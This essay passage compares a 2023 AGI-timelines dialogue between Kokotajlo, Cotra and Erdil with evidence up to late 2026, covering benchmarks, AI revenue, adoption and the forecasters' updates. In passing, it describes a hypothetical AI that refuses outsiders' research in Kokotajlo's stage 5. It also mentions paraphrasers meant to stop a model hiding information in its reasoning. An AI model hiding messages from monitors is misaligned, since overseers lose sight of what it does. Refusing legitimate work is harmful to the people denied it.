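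OpenAI had raised the issue in July 2026 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The company said GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores had puzzled it because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. In one of the benchmark's games, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

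For Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than in the standard harness at maximum effort. On the games it solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

Which figure is right depends on the question. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under similar conditions. For Cotra's question the adapter seems fairer, because a person who spends an hour with a new game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. A harness would spoil the test if its designers had built knowledge of the games into it. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize,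 made the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejected harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that were not developed for it and are available to every customer.

### Has any system passed?

Nothing published by the end of 2025, the year Cotra named, met her description, though SIMA 2 came closest. Astra's result, from September 2026, is much stronger evidence of learning. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, which it tracked in its own shorthand. That is efficient in-context learning, and in OpenAI's launch announcement, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark.

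The main doubt is what Astra had practised on. ARC Prize scored it on private games, so it probably could not have memorised them. But anyone could play other games in the same format, and a company could have built thousands of its own for training. In that case, Astra had learned new games of a familiar type, while Cotra's test requires a new type. Cotra later described this problem in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a written exchange with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. When they discussed which observations would separate their views, she said that good tests of transfer are hard to construct because outsiders don't know what AI companies train their models on.

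Cotra's wording does not require real-time play. She used a shooter as an example, but a system that went from visual novels to a turn-based strategy game would also qualify. Speed matters a great deal for a shooter, though. In 2025, a commenter on a related Manifold market, *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games*, estimated that competent play requires a response within about 300 milliseconds, while models like Claude and Gemini took tens of seconds per move, roughly a hundred times as long. SIMA 2 can act in real time, but nobody has shown it learning a new type of game as efficiently as Astra learns abstract puzzles.

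That market requires at least amateur-level play in most of a wide variety of games, with no practice beforehand and with improvement no more than about ten times slower than a person's. In April 2026, Manifold traders put the chance of this by 2028 at 47%. One trader cited a benchmark on which the leading model scored 21% and people scored 84%. These figures predate Astra, as does the Earthborne Rangers experiment, whose three models all scored 1.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3. Repeating that experiment with Astra would be informative because a board game with a thick rulebook is very different from an ARC-AGI-3 puzzle. If Astra improved steadily over 30 playthroughs, its ARC-AGI-3 score would be much harder to attribute to practice on similar games.

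Someone who held Erdil's 2023 view should therefore have moved somewhat towards Cotra's by now, though not as far as an unqualified pass would justify. Narayanan, who expects real-world testing to limit the pace of AI, told Cotra that significant generalisation from games to more open-ended tasks would count strongly against his view. ARC-AGI-3 tests only games, so success on it would not meet that standard.

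Erdil commented on how his views had changed in 2025, before SIMA 2 and ARC-AGI-3, and did not mention games. He said AI had become useful faster than he expected, and he shortened his median somewhat. He said he did not shorten it further because he thought progress in staying coherent over long contexts, acting independently and managing a task from start to finish was still "fairly 'on trend'".

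## How long does it take for a capability to become useful?

A capable model becomes useful only after someone builds it into a working system and other people start using it. The participants in the 2023 dialogue called the tedious engineering and integration work "schlep". They disagreed about how long schlep takes and whether it explained why language models had produced so little economic value by 2023.

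### Reliability, products and adoption

At least three delays separate a capability from its practical value, though the dialogue often treats them as one. Developers have to make a model do reliably what it can already do some of the time. They or other companies have to build a product that gives the model the right files and tools and lets people check its work. Employers then have to buy the product and rearrange jobs around it. The table uses an AI bookkeeper as an example.

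| Delay | What has to happen | Does it postpone the remote-jobs date? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The model stops making the occasional error that ruins a set of accounts | Yes |
| Product | Someone connects the model to bank records, invoices and tax forms | Only if this reveals that the model can't do the job |
| Adoption | Firms come to trust the system and hand over the work | No |

The remote-jobs question is about when AI could replace people, so only reliability directly affects the answer. A system that gets one set of accounts in ten wrong can't replace a bookkeeper, but a good system could, even if nobody has bought it. Product work is harder to classify, because the question is unclear about how much integration people may do before a system counts as able to replace them. Davidson's model avoids this problem by counting a task only if organisations could adapt their work to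 the AI within a year.

Products and adoption can still affect the date indirectly. Sales help pay for larger training runs, and in Kokotajlo's six-stage scenario a model keeps improving because its developer trains it on the tasks that a huge number of customers give it.

Kokotajlo roughly estimated the reliability delay in an early 2025 comment under the dialogue. He expected that by the end of that year an AI would excel at RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, and would write machine-learning papers by itself. But he expected the papers to often contain bugs and almost always be unimportant, and AI companies to laugh at the idea of giving such a system many chips and leaving it to work. He thought AI might need two more years to do the research reliably.

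### Why products came late

In the dialogue by Habryka and colleagues, Cotra said that the products of 2023 were about as good as she had naively expected them to be in 2021. She attributed the delay to the amount of detail in the real world, which makes it "a huge pain" to get anything working. Since 2020, she had also repeatedly misjudged how well impressive lab results would turn into economic value. This was one reason she thought an automated engineer might need four orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-4.

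Kokotajlo accepted that products had been slow, but he thought this was because companies need time to fix problems and find customers, not because the models lacked the ability. He was willing to bet that if AI progress stopped in 2023 and people kept building on the existing models, AI would produce orders of magnitude more economic value in 2030. Another participant doubted that the value would grow even a hundredfold, and Kokotajlo conceded that this might be the upper limit.

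The forecasters disagree about whether good AI products were lacking in 2023 because the models weren't capable enough or because people hadn't yet built products with them. This matters because only a lack of ability would postpone the date when AI can do remote jobs. The lack of good products in 2023 couldn't settle the disagreement, since it would be expected under either explanation.

Later data on programmers give Cotra's explanation some support. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub from 2022 to 2026. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. The tools' effects grew with each generation, and changes in the effects followed major model launches. If the older models had already been capable enough and lacked only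 good products, the launch of a new model should have mattered less. But companies also changed their products over this period, from tools that complete a line of code to agents that work alone, so the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

Kokotajlo's second argument was that AI companies would use automated engineers long before the rest of the economy did. Much of the schlep comes from making a product that ordinary customers can use, and a company can skip that work when its own researchers are the users. He also expected that by the time AI could work as a remote engineer, it could do much of the remaining schlep itself. Another participant agreed.

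One reader of the dialogue worried that an AI worker might cost $200 an hour if a system that matched people cost about 300 times as much as GPT-4 to train and to run. Someone replied that developers would split the extra computation between a larger model and more training data, so running costs would rise only about 15-fold, to perhaps $15 an hour. They added that AI companies would pay even $200 an hour for an engineer who worked many times faster than a person.

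In early 2025 there were signs that AI companies would not move first. One commenter was surprised by how little interest the companies had shown in agents, and another suggested they were less willing than independent researchers to let agents run freely on their machines. That has changed. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which covers the company's filing for a stock-market listing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026.

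Erdil was more concerned with adoption. Cotra asked him whether perfect digital copies of a productive person would transform the world. He said they would eventually, but he expected a delay of a few years, perhaps as long as a decade, because people wouldn't start using the technology immediately. Perfect copies would have no reliability problem, so the delay he described is only the time the economy needs to adjust. One participant objected that the delay was more plausible for copies of people than for AGI, because developers could more easily extend AGI beyond human ability.

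A delay of this size does little to explain Erdil's median of 40 years, which is a forecast of what AI will be able to do. If the question were about jobs that AI had actually taken over, the delay would matter much more to the shorter forecasts. Adding five years to each median gives 9, 18 and 45 years, which reduces Erdil's wait from ten times Kokotajlo's to five times. Erdil also did not expect slow adoption to hold the economy back indefinitely. He thought the chance was well under 50% that regulation, cautious companies, shortages of capital and similar obstacles would keep capable AI from speeding up economic growth at least tenfold.

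### Newman's objection

Steve Newman, who writes a blog about AI, objected to schlep as an explanation. He argued that an AI ready for 99% of remote jobs would have to manage software projects that take a reasonably skilled engineer one week. If schlep were the only obstacle, he said, someone should already have shown a language model completing at least one such project in a friendly laboratory setting, where the result didn't need to be a finished product and the model didn't have to cope with a company's old code. He also asked how schlep could explain the absence of such results in 2023 and still allow AI to replace 99% of remote workers within four years.

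Kokotajlo replied that he was claiming only that the models of 2023 could produce at least ten times as much economic value as they did. He did not think they could replace 99% of remote workers, or automate much of AI research, even with a century of schlep. He compared the models to the internet of 2000, whose hardware could already have supported Twitter or Tinder, though founders took years to form companies and test the ideas. Newman agreed and dropped the objection.

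Kokotajlo blamed schlep for how little existing models earned, but his four-year forecast depended on new models that could do more. The two men still disagreed about how soon those would come. Kokotajlo argued that models were bad at long tasks because nobody had trained them for it, and asked why everything the AI companies might try by 2030 should fail. He noted that the first language models had also been poor chatbots until developers trained them to be helpful. Newman replied that he wasn't confident the companies would fail by 2030, but that language models had improved so quickly because developers had an enormous supply of text. He said there was no similar supply of records showing how people think through a week of work or debug a complicated program. He expected the problem to need new techniques, and thought a solution that people could use in the field was unlikely by 2027.

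The demonstrations Newman asked for now exist, at least for one kind of project. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes large software engineering (SWE) projects whose results are easy to check. An AI can build such software one piece at a time, testing as it goes, and much software consists of many separate, straightforward tasks. Progress is harder when the work requires clever ideas or a careful understanding of the whole, as with complex algorithms or systems that run many processes at once.

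Newman was therefore right that the models of 2023 needed more than refinement. He seems to have overestimated how long the missing abilities would take to develop, at least for tasks where a computer can check the result. This may be because automatic tests let developers train a model on long tasks without records of how people did them. Redwood Research's account also supports Kokotajlo's belief that AI would take over a lot of schlep, because these agents are best at tedious, piecemeal work. But many remote jobs have no equivalent of a software test, so success on software projects is weaker evidence about those jobs.

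### Erdil's median world

Kokotajlo and Cotra talked mostly about the next few years. Erdil's description of his median world extends into the early 2030s and is specific enough to check.

| What Erdil expected | His date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs of 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP | 2028 to 2033 | Not yet due |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps 2028 | AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025 |
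| Individual AI companies earning about $30 billion a year | 2033 | Anthropic passed this in 2026, and OpenAI's current pace is about $50 billion |
| An industry that is valuable but not transformative | 2033 | Still a fair description |

He also expected more reliable image generation and models that could handle more complicated coding without mistakes. He thought the AI industry would resemble the technology industry of 2023, and said he wouldn't be surprised if economic growth accelerated mildly.

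Erdil's forecast for computation was close to the trend. GPT-4's training used around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to outside estimates. If the largest training runs grow 4.1-fold a year from its release in March 2023, they will reach 10²⁸ FLOP in 2027 and 10³⁰ in 2030. On that trend, the largest runs had used well under a tenth of 10²⁸ FLOP when AI reached the olympiad standard. Erdil seems to have judged the growth of computation fairly well but underestimated how much developers would get from each operation.

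Erdil's revenue forecast was much too low. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, predicted this in a January 2025 comment under the dialogue. OpenAI had earned $4 billion in 2024, and AI companies' revenue seemed to be tripling every year, which would bring OpenAI to about $30 billion in 2026. Erdil's forecast required growth of only about 25% a year from the same $4 billion.

OpenAI's revenue has stayed close to Greenblatt's line. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites an unnamed source for revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. If OpenAI keeps that pace through December, it will earn about $29 billion in revenue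 over the last three quarters of 2026.

Anthropic has grown faster. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). It made almost $17 billion more in the third quarter. Over the twelve months to September 2026 it took in about $35 billion, so it reached Erdil's figure in less than three years instead of ten. The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but both are far ahead of his forecast.

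Growth has recently slowed. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue did not change between September and November, and EconoTimes reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections.

### Why revenue doesn't settle the question

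AI revenue has grown much faster than Erdil expected, which counts against his timing. Customers are paying for work they consider useful, and he had not expected AI to do so much of it so soon. He acknowledged in early 2025 that the revenue comparison particularly struck him.

AI revenue is still consistent with Erdil's claim that AI would not transform the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, about a thousand times as much. The largest technology companies each take in hundreds of billions of dollars, so AI companies could multiply their revenue several times and still fit Erdil's picture of an industry like the tech industry of 2023.

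Revenue can also understate what AI does. If a company pays $5,000 for AI to do work that used to cost $100,000 in wages, only the $5,000 counts as AI revenue. At that ratio, $108 billion of revenue would correspond to more than $2 trillion of human work. The actual ratio is unknown, and much AI use adds to what workers do without replacing them. To judge whether AI is transforming the economy, forecasters need to look at what people produce with it.

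Losses add to the uncertainty, because some customers may be buying AI for less than it costs to provide. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Anthropic came much closer to covering its costs, with an operating loss of $567 million. These losses include the cost of developing future models, so they don't prove that current products are unprofitable. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The company evidently expects growth to continue, but its expectation isn't independent evidence that it will.

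Still, if the two companies' combined revenue tripled every year, it would reach about $1 trillion a year in late 2028 and $3 trillion in late 2029. Revenue of $3 trillion would be between 2% and 3% of world output and hard to describe as just another part of the technology industry. Erdil's phrase "valuable but not transformative" could remain accurate for years or become wrong well before 2033, depending on how long the growth lasts.

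### Programmers and everyone else

In January 2025 Cotra noticed that the benefits of AI were very uneven. Her friends who programmed were getting real value from agents by giving them tasks that would take a person between a few minutes and an hour, but agents were still useless to her. She had expected to have an assistant by then that could book flights, reserve restaurants and shop for simple goods, and had expected this to come before AI could do programming tasks that take more than an hour.

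She took the lack of such an assistant as evidence for a longer timeline. She said most people expect a technology to become slightly useful to them, then very useful, long before it is powerful enough to be dangerous. AI was following that pattern for programmers but not for many others. Kokotajlo was less troubled, because he had expected useful assistants only a year or two before superintelligence. He reasoned that a company that had run a popular assistant for two years should be able to build a version that greatly accelerated its own research.

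The GitHub study shows that even the programmers' gains shrink between writing code and releasing it to users. A commit is a bundle of related changes that a developer saves, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review and merge changes, and a release is a packaged version for users. The table shows activity after developers had adopted all three generations of AI tools, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

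| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a "weak link" model. Each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort such as reviewing code, and a shortage of one limits the value of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. With equal weights, chosen here only to keep the example simple, the formula is

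output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1 and AI doubles the code, output rises by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. When that 26% gain feeds into another stage of the same kind, the final output rises by just 10%. If AI could also supply the human effort, doubling both inputs would double the output.

This helps explain how AI can be impressive yet have a modest economic effect. It is also compatible with very different forecasts. In Erdil's median scenario, people remain necessary at some stages, which limits the gains for decades. Kokotajlo expects AI to take over those stages soon, and output could then rise abruptly after years of small gains. Slow growth in releases is therefore weak evidence about how far away full automation is.

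Customers have gained even less. Demirer and colleagues tracked new software in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since the middle of 2025, sharply in Apple's store, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. A growing share of the apps attract very few users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and there isn't enough data to tell which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI could be more useful.

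Outside programming, many people have access to AI but fewer use it deeply. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists, many of whom need to analyse data, in February and March 2026. It found that 81% of respondents had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run the analysis themselves. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users. Cotra's observation was therefore still largely correct in early 2026, although the survey may already be out of date, since Anthropic earned more than three times as much in the third quarter of the year as in the first.

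Firms have increased their use quickly after an initial purchase. The number of customers that had paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year rose from about 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 in September 2026. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning roughly that existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year before. For these firms, the delay between trying AI and relying on it heavily seems shorter than the few years Erdil expected even for perfect copies of a worker. But they were among the earliest to adopt AI, and the figures exclude firms that have bought nothing.

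Companies are now trying to reach other kinds of workers. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for high-volume tasks such as processing invoices and entering data, and it has begun selling a version of ChatGPT for investment banking. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, success depended on how well people understood the problem they wanted to solve, not on whether they had trained as programmers. Lack of programming skill may therefore not be the main obstacle for new users, which should make agents useful in many more jobs. But this also means that agents still rely on a worker who knows the field, and a system that could replace 99% of remote workers would have to do without one.

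## What evidence did each say would change their mind, and has it appeared?

Near the end of the 2023 session, all three forecasters said how likely they would consider AGI by 2027 at each stage of Kokotajlo's six-stage scenario. Their answers are the most precise record of what evidence they thought should change their minds. The dates of all six stages have now passed.

The forecasters also made looser statements. Erdil and Cotra said they would shorten their timelines if AI succeeded in Cotra's video-game test. Kokotajlo said he would change his mind if he found other scenarios more plausible. He also told a reader he would admit to being "totally wrong about something" if AI made no significant progress on long-term memory and exploratory work within four years. Coding agents now test and revise their own work for hours, so he probably won't have to make that admission.

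Kokotajlo asked Erdil to name a coding task that would make him expect AGI much sooner if AI could do it by 2025. The conversation moved on to transfer, and Erdil didn't name one.

### The six-stage scenario

| Stage | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early 2024 | A company releases a model better than GPT-4 that can read a screen and produce keystrokes, mouse clicks and images |
| 2 | Third quarter of 2024 | The company trains the model as a general-purpose assistant, which people leave working in the background |
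| 3 | Early 2025 | A bigger model with better supporting software plays board games and some video games decently on the first try |
| 4 | Third quarter of 2025 | A newer model keeps learning from its customers' tasks, millions of people treat it as a coworker, and AI researchers reportedly become twice as productive |
| 5 | Early 2026 | The next version does nearly all of its developer's AI research but refuses to help outsiders with theirs |
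| 6 | Third quarter of 2026 | Superintelligent AGI exists, whatever definition one prefers |

Kokotajlo had written the scenario hastily and asked for help making it more precise. Erdil warned that the stages were so vague that people would struggle to tell whether they had happened. Stages 4 and 5 are also in some tension. In stage 4, the company is rumoured to be planning to keep the next version from the public so that competitors can't use it, but in stage 5 it releases that version. A reader asked Kokotajlo why the company would release it.

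### From probabilities to odds

The table gives each forecaster's probability of AGI by 2027, from the text by Habryka and colleagues. The number in brackets is the Bayes factor for that stage. For example, Kokotajlo's move from 70% to 90% raises his odds from 2.3:1 to 9:1, a factor of 3.9.

| Stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% (1) | 28% (1.6) | 6% (1) |
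| 2 | 65% (1.9) | 37% (1.5) | 12% (2.1) |
| 3 | 70% (1.3) | 50% (1.7) | 15% (1.3) |
| 4 | 90% (3.9) | 75% (3.0) | 30% (2.4) |
| 5 | 95% (2.1) | 87% (2.2) | 95% (44) |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Between the start and stage 4, the odds rise 9-fold for Kokotajlo, 12-fold for Cotra and about 7-fold for Erdil. The three therefore interpreted the early stages in much the same way, and the gaps between their probabilities at stage 4 come mostly from their different starting probabilities. With Kokotajlo's factor of 9, Erdil would have reached 36% instead of 30%. With his own factor and Kokotajlo's starting probability of 50%, he would have reached 87%.

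The answers may look more alike than if each forecaster had written privately, because Kokotajlo posted his figures with the question, Erdil answered next, and Cotra went last.

Cotra's updates are the most evenly spread. She said the whole scenario seemed plausible to her, and she was mainly unsure whether each stage would need more computation or more engineering than Kokotajlo had allowed. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's odds did not change at stage 1, presumably because both expected a better multimodal model soon anyway. Their odds roughly doubled at stage 2, when AI became a working agent. Kokotajlo later guessed that stage 2 would also be the largest update for Steve Newman, the reader who doubted that language models could manage week-long projects, because it would show that developers had found a way to train models to work continuously.

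### What "all the work" meant

Erdil's factor of 44 at stage 5 is by far the largest in the table, and it depends on one sentence in the scenario, which describes the AI as "basically doing all the work by itself". Erdil took this to mean all the work of running an AI company. He could hardly imagine an AI doing that without already being AGI, so on his reading stage 5 comes close to stating that AGI has arrived.

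Cotra was surprised by Erdil's 95%. She thought that someone with a timeline of several decades should expect about a decade of work to remain even if research sped up greatly. She had understood the scenario to mean that AI systems did the research while people managed them, as managers at a technology company manage employees. In her view, an AI could do machine-learning research almost independently without being able to do everything else. She had expected Erdil, who put more emphasis on weak transfer, to agree.

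On that reading, Erdil's probability would stay at or slightly above its stage 4 level of 30%.

The narrower reading makes the forecasters' disagreement much larger. Before the scenario began, Kokotajlo's odds of AGI by 2027 were about 16 times Erdil's. At stage 5, with Kokotajlo at 95% and Erdil at 30%, his odds would be 44 times Erdil's. Their forecasts would have moved further apart over more than two years of watching the same events, even though they agreed about most of them. On this reading, they disagree about whether automated AI research leads quickly to AI that can do everything else. The table doesn't show this disagreement because it lists 95 for both.

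### What if a stage came late?

Kokotajlo asked only how the forecasts would change if his scenario came true. But anyone who would raise a forecast on seeing a stage must lower it, at least slightly, on not seeing it. The probabilities are linked by

P(AGI) = P(stage) × P(AGI if stage happens) + P(no stage) × P(AGI if it doesn't)

This limits the probability each forecaster could have given, when the session began, to the world reaching stage 4 on time. For Kokotajlo, whose figures were 50% and 90%, the limit is 56%. It is 27% for Cotra and 20% for Erdil.

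A missed stage could also lower a forecast substantially. Cotra never gave a probability for stage 4, but suppose she had given it a 20% chance of arriving on time. That possibility would contribute 15 percentage points (20% of 75%) to her initial 20% probability of AGI by 2027, and the other 5 points would have to come from the remaining 80% of cases. If the stage failed to arrive on time, her probability should therefore have fallen to about 6%. Several stages did arrive late or only in part, but none of the forecasters had said what they would conclude from that.

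### The first four stages and what happened

AI developed in roughly the order Kokotajlo described, but more slowly. OpenAI released GPT-4o, which handled text, images and speech, in May 2024. That October, Anthropic's Claude became able to read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard. The bigger model in Stage 3 arrived on time if GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, counts. The game-playing took much longer, as the first ARC-AGI-3 scores showed in March 2026.

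When Ryan Greenblatt reviewed the dialogue in January 2025, he found that progress in Kokotajlo's scenario was substantially, though not hugely, faster than actual progress in 2024. He couldn't tell whether Kokotajlo had meant the scenario as his main expectation or as a fast case with perhaps a 25% chance. Kokotajlo replied that he had written it as a thought experiment to find out how people would respond to evidence, and that it had never been his median prediction. He said his median for AGI had been 2027, about a year later than in the scenario.

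In a 2026 comment, Kokotajlo judged that the world was roughly at stage 4, a few months behind the scenario. He thought the description was basically right, except that models did not yet learn continually from use. Companies did retrain them about once a month on new data, and Anthropic researchers were claiming that continual learning would be solved that year.

Another commenter doubted that training on customers' tasks was a large part of how new models improved, though they said outsiders couldn't be sure. They also thought the description of AI as a trusted coworker fit programmers but perhaps not others, since they themselves still used AI mostly as a chatbot. Cotra had given weight to the same point in January 2025, when she said her timeline would have matched Kokotajlo's if the fast benchmark progress of 2024 had come with an assistant that could shop and book meetings for her.

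One part of stage 4 was probably too conservative. The scenario has a twofold gain in output, but Anthropic's research staff have reported a fourfold gain.

A participant in the 2026 exchange suggested multiplying every wait by 1.7. They dated stage 2 to the second quarter of 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model made agents a big deal, and stage 3 to the last quarter of that year, when they first felt comfortable leaving AI-written code unreviewed. The table applies this correction to all six stages, counting from November 2023 to the middle of each quarter.

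| Stage | Scenario | 1.7 times the wait | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early 2024 | April 2024 | Happened during 2024 |
| 2 | Third quarter of 2024 | February 2025 | Happened in 2025 |
| 3 | Early 2025 | December 2025 | Happened, though the game-playing came later |
| 4 | Third quarter of 2025 | November 2026 | True of programmers, less so of others |
| 5 | Early 2026 | September 2027 | Has not happened |
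| 6 | Third quarter of 2026 | July 2028 | Has not happened |

Kokotajlo agreed with the correction. He added that his real prediction in 2023 would have looked like the scenario stretched by another one to two years, with superintelligence arriving between the third quarter of 2027 and the third quarter of 2028. The corrected date of July 2028 falls just inside that range, so events so far fit the slow end of his real prediction.

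### Did they update as they said they would?

If stage 4 has arrived, the three forecasters' answers from 2023 imply probabilities of 90%, 75% and 30% for AGI within about two and a half years. A commenter raised this in 2026 and thought all three forecasters' actual probabilities were lower.

Part of the difference could come from the delay, because the answers concerned AGI by 2027 and a late stage 4 leaves less time before that deadline. If stage 4 arrived in mid-2026, a year and a half would remain until the end of 2027 instead of nearly two and a half. Assuming a constant monthly chance of AGI after stage 4, the three probabilities would then fall to 77%, 58% and 20%.

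Erdil offered a different explanation. He could no longer remember how he had understood stage 4 when he gave it 30%. But he did not now see a 30% chance of superintelligent AGI within a few years, so he concluded that he must have been picturing something more impressive than what had happened. He said the world of 2026 was around the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected in late 2023, meaning that AI had progressed faster than in at least three-quarters of the futures he had considered. An update from 6% to 30% would have required progress at the 90th percentile or beyond.

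These figures are consistent with his putting the chance of stage 4 at no more than 20%, and his memory of his general expectations may well be right. Still, a forecaster who can't recall what a description meant can always decide afterwards that events fell short of it, while Kokotajlo could easily count a loose description as fulfilled. Erdil remarked that his warning about vague stages had come true, whereas many of his predictions about AI had consistently underestimated its pace.

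### Stages 5 and 6

In Stage 5, an AI does almost all of a company's research while people watch the results, make suggestions and try to understand its experiments. AI companies have automated much of the engineering, but people still choose the problems and decide what counts as success.

A test from July 2026 separates the two kinds of work. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers. They did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run with an OpenAI model had the same kinds of failure. Two cases is a small sample, and the newest models may do better. Still, a system that did nearly all of a leading company's research should usually satisfy people who had worked on the same question.

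Stage 5 has therefore not arrived, even on Cotra's narrower reading, so Erdil's 95% does not yet apply. AI does much of the research labour under human direction, which is a partial version of what Cotra described. Erdil said he would barely update in that situation.

Stage 6 did not happen in the third quarter of 2026. Kokotajlo's condition was demanding, since superintelligence "by whatever definition" has to meet every reasonable definition. But current systems fall clearly short, because companies still need people for most remote jobs. Kokotajlo's actual median could still prove right. It will have been too early if 2028 ends without superintelligence, though a forecaster should expect an event to come after the median date half the time.

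### The bet from the dinner

On 29 November 2023, a few weeks after the dialogue appeared, Kokotajlo posted a comment about his dinner with Erdil and a possible bet they had found. The bet was the kind of test he had asked for during the session.

Kokotajlo trained as a philosopher and does not write code, but he had many ideas for machine-learning experiments that a few engineers could have built for him. Some would measure whether a model had dangerous capabilities. Others involved paraphrasers, which are models that reword another model's written reasoning to keep that model from hiding information in the exact wording. The bet was about when AI assistants could replace the engineers for most of these ideas. Kokotajlo would still design each experiment and interpret the results, while the assistant discussed the plan with him and wrote and debugged the code.

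Kokotajlo's 4-year forecast runs until November 2027, and Erdil's 15-year forecast runs until November 2038. They didn't bet money, but they agreed that Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view if the predicted event happened within 4 years, and that Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's if it did not.

Such a test can be informative whether it succeeds or fails. Suppose Kokotajlo's view implied a 70% chance of success within four years and Erdil's implied 10%. An observer who had considered the two views equally likely would give Kokotajlo's a probability of 88% after a success, and Erdil's 75% after a failure.

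Neither man seems to have announced a result, but the evidence favours Kokotajlo. *Frontier coding agents can now implement an AlphaZero* describes an experiment close to what he had in mind. Four coding agents each had three hours on an ordinary computer to build, from a short description, a program that learns Connect Four by playing against itself, in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero. The first player in Connect Four can always force a win, so a program could beat a perfect opponent only by playing flawlessly. Programs built by Claude Opus 4.7 beat a perfect opponent in seven of eight attempts, while no other agent managed more than two. In January 2026, when work on the test began, no leading agent could complete the task reliably.

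Agents can also handle much larger programs. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI models write their own versions of existing software. Models reproduced 17 of the 25 programs perfectly in at least one attempt, and scored above 99% on four more. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both reproduced a 16,000-line program for analysing evolutionary trees, in several programming languages, for between $100 and $400.

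MirrorCode is easier than Kokotajlo's experiments in one respect, because the original program shows what the right output is. A new experiment has nothing to check against, so a bug can produce a result that looks like a discovery. An engineer might notice the bug, but Kokotajlo can't read the code. He needs an assistant that is right nearly every time, and agents are much weaker by that standard. Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have an even chance of completing some easily checked software tasks that take a person years. At 90% reliability, it expected AI to complete tasks that take a person hours or days.

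The July research test is encouraging for Kokotajlo on this point, because the agents did all the engineering and failed at the parts he would do himself. He has probably already been proved right about small experiments, and there is still until November 2027 for him to be proved right about the rest. A success in 2026 or 2027 would come more than ten years before the earliest date Erdil considered likely.

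### Why money bets on AGI are hard to arrange

Several readers wanted to bet money. One offered to bet Kokotajlo low hundreds of dollars that world energy use would not grow 100-fold by the end of 2028, and suggested $100 at 10 to 1. Kokotajlo expected almost all the growth to come just before 2031, so he could lose this bet even if his forecast was right.

Another reader proposed an even bet of $10,000 on superintelligence, to be settled by a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The reader would pay if the question resolved by the end of 2028 and would otherwise collect in January 2029. The reader set the sum in January 2025 dollars so that inflation wouldn't change the stakes.

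The remaining difficulty is that the believer in short timelines gets paid only after superintelligence arrives. By then they may be dead, or so rich that $10,000 makes no difference. The sceptic collects in an ordinary world where money is as useful as before. If p is the believer's probability of superintelligence by the deadline and v is the value of a dollar afterwards compared with a dollar today, the believer's expected gain is

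stake × (p × v − (1 − p))

With p at 60% and v at 1, the believer expects to gain $2,000. If a dollar is worth half as much after superintelligence, they expect to lose $1,000 on the same bet. If money is worthless by then, they should refuse at any odds, however sure they are. Refusing such a bet is therefore weak evidence of what a person believes.

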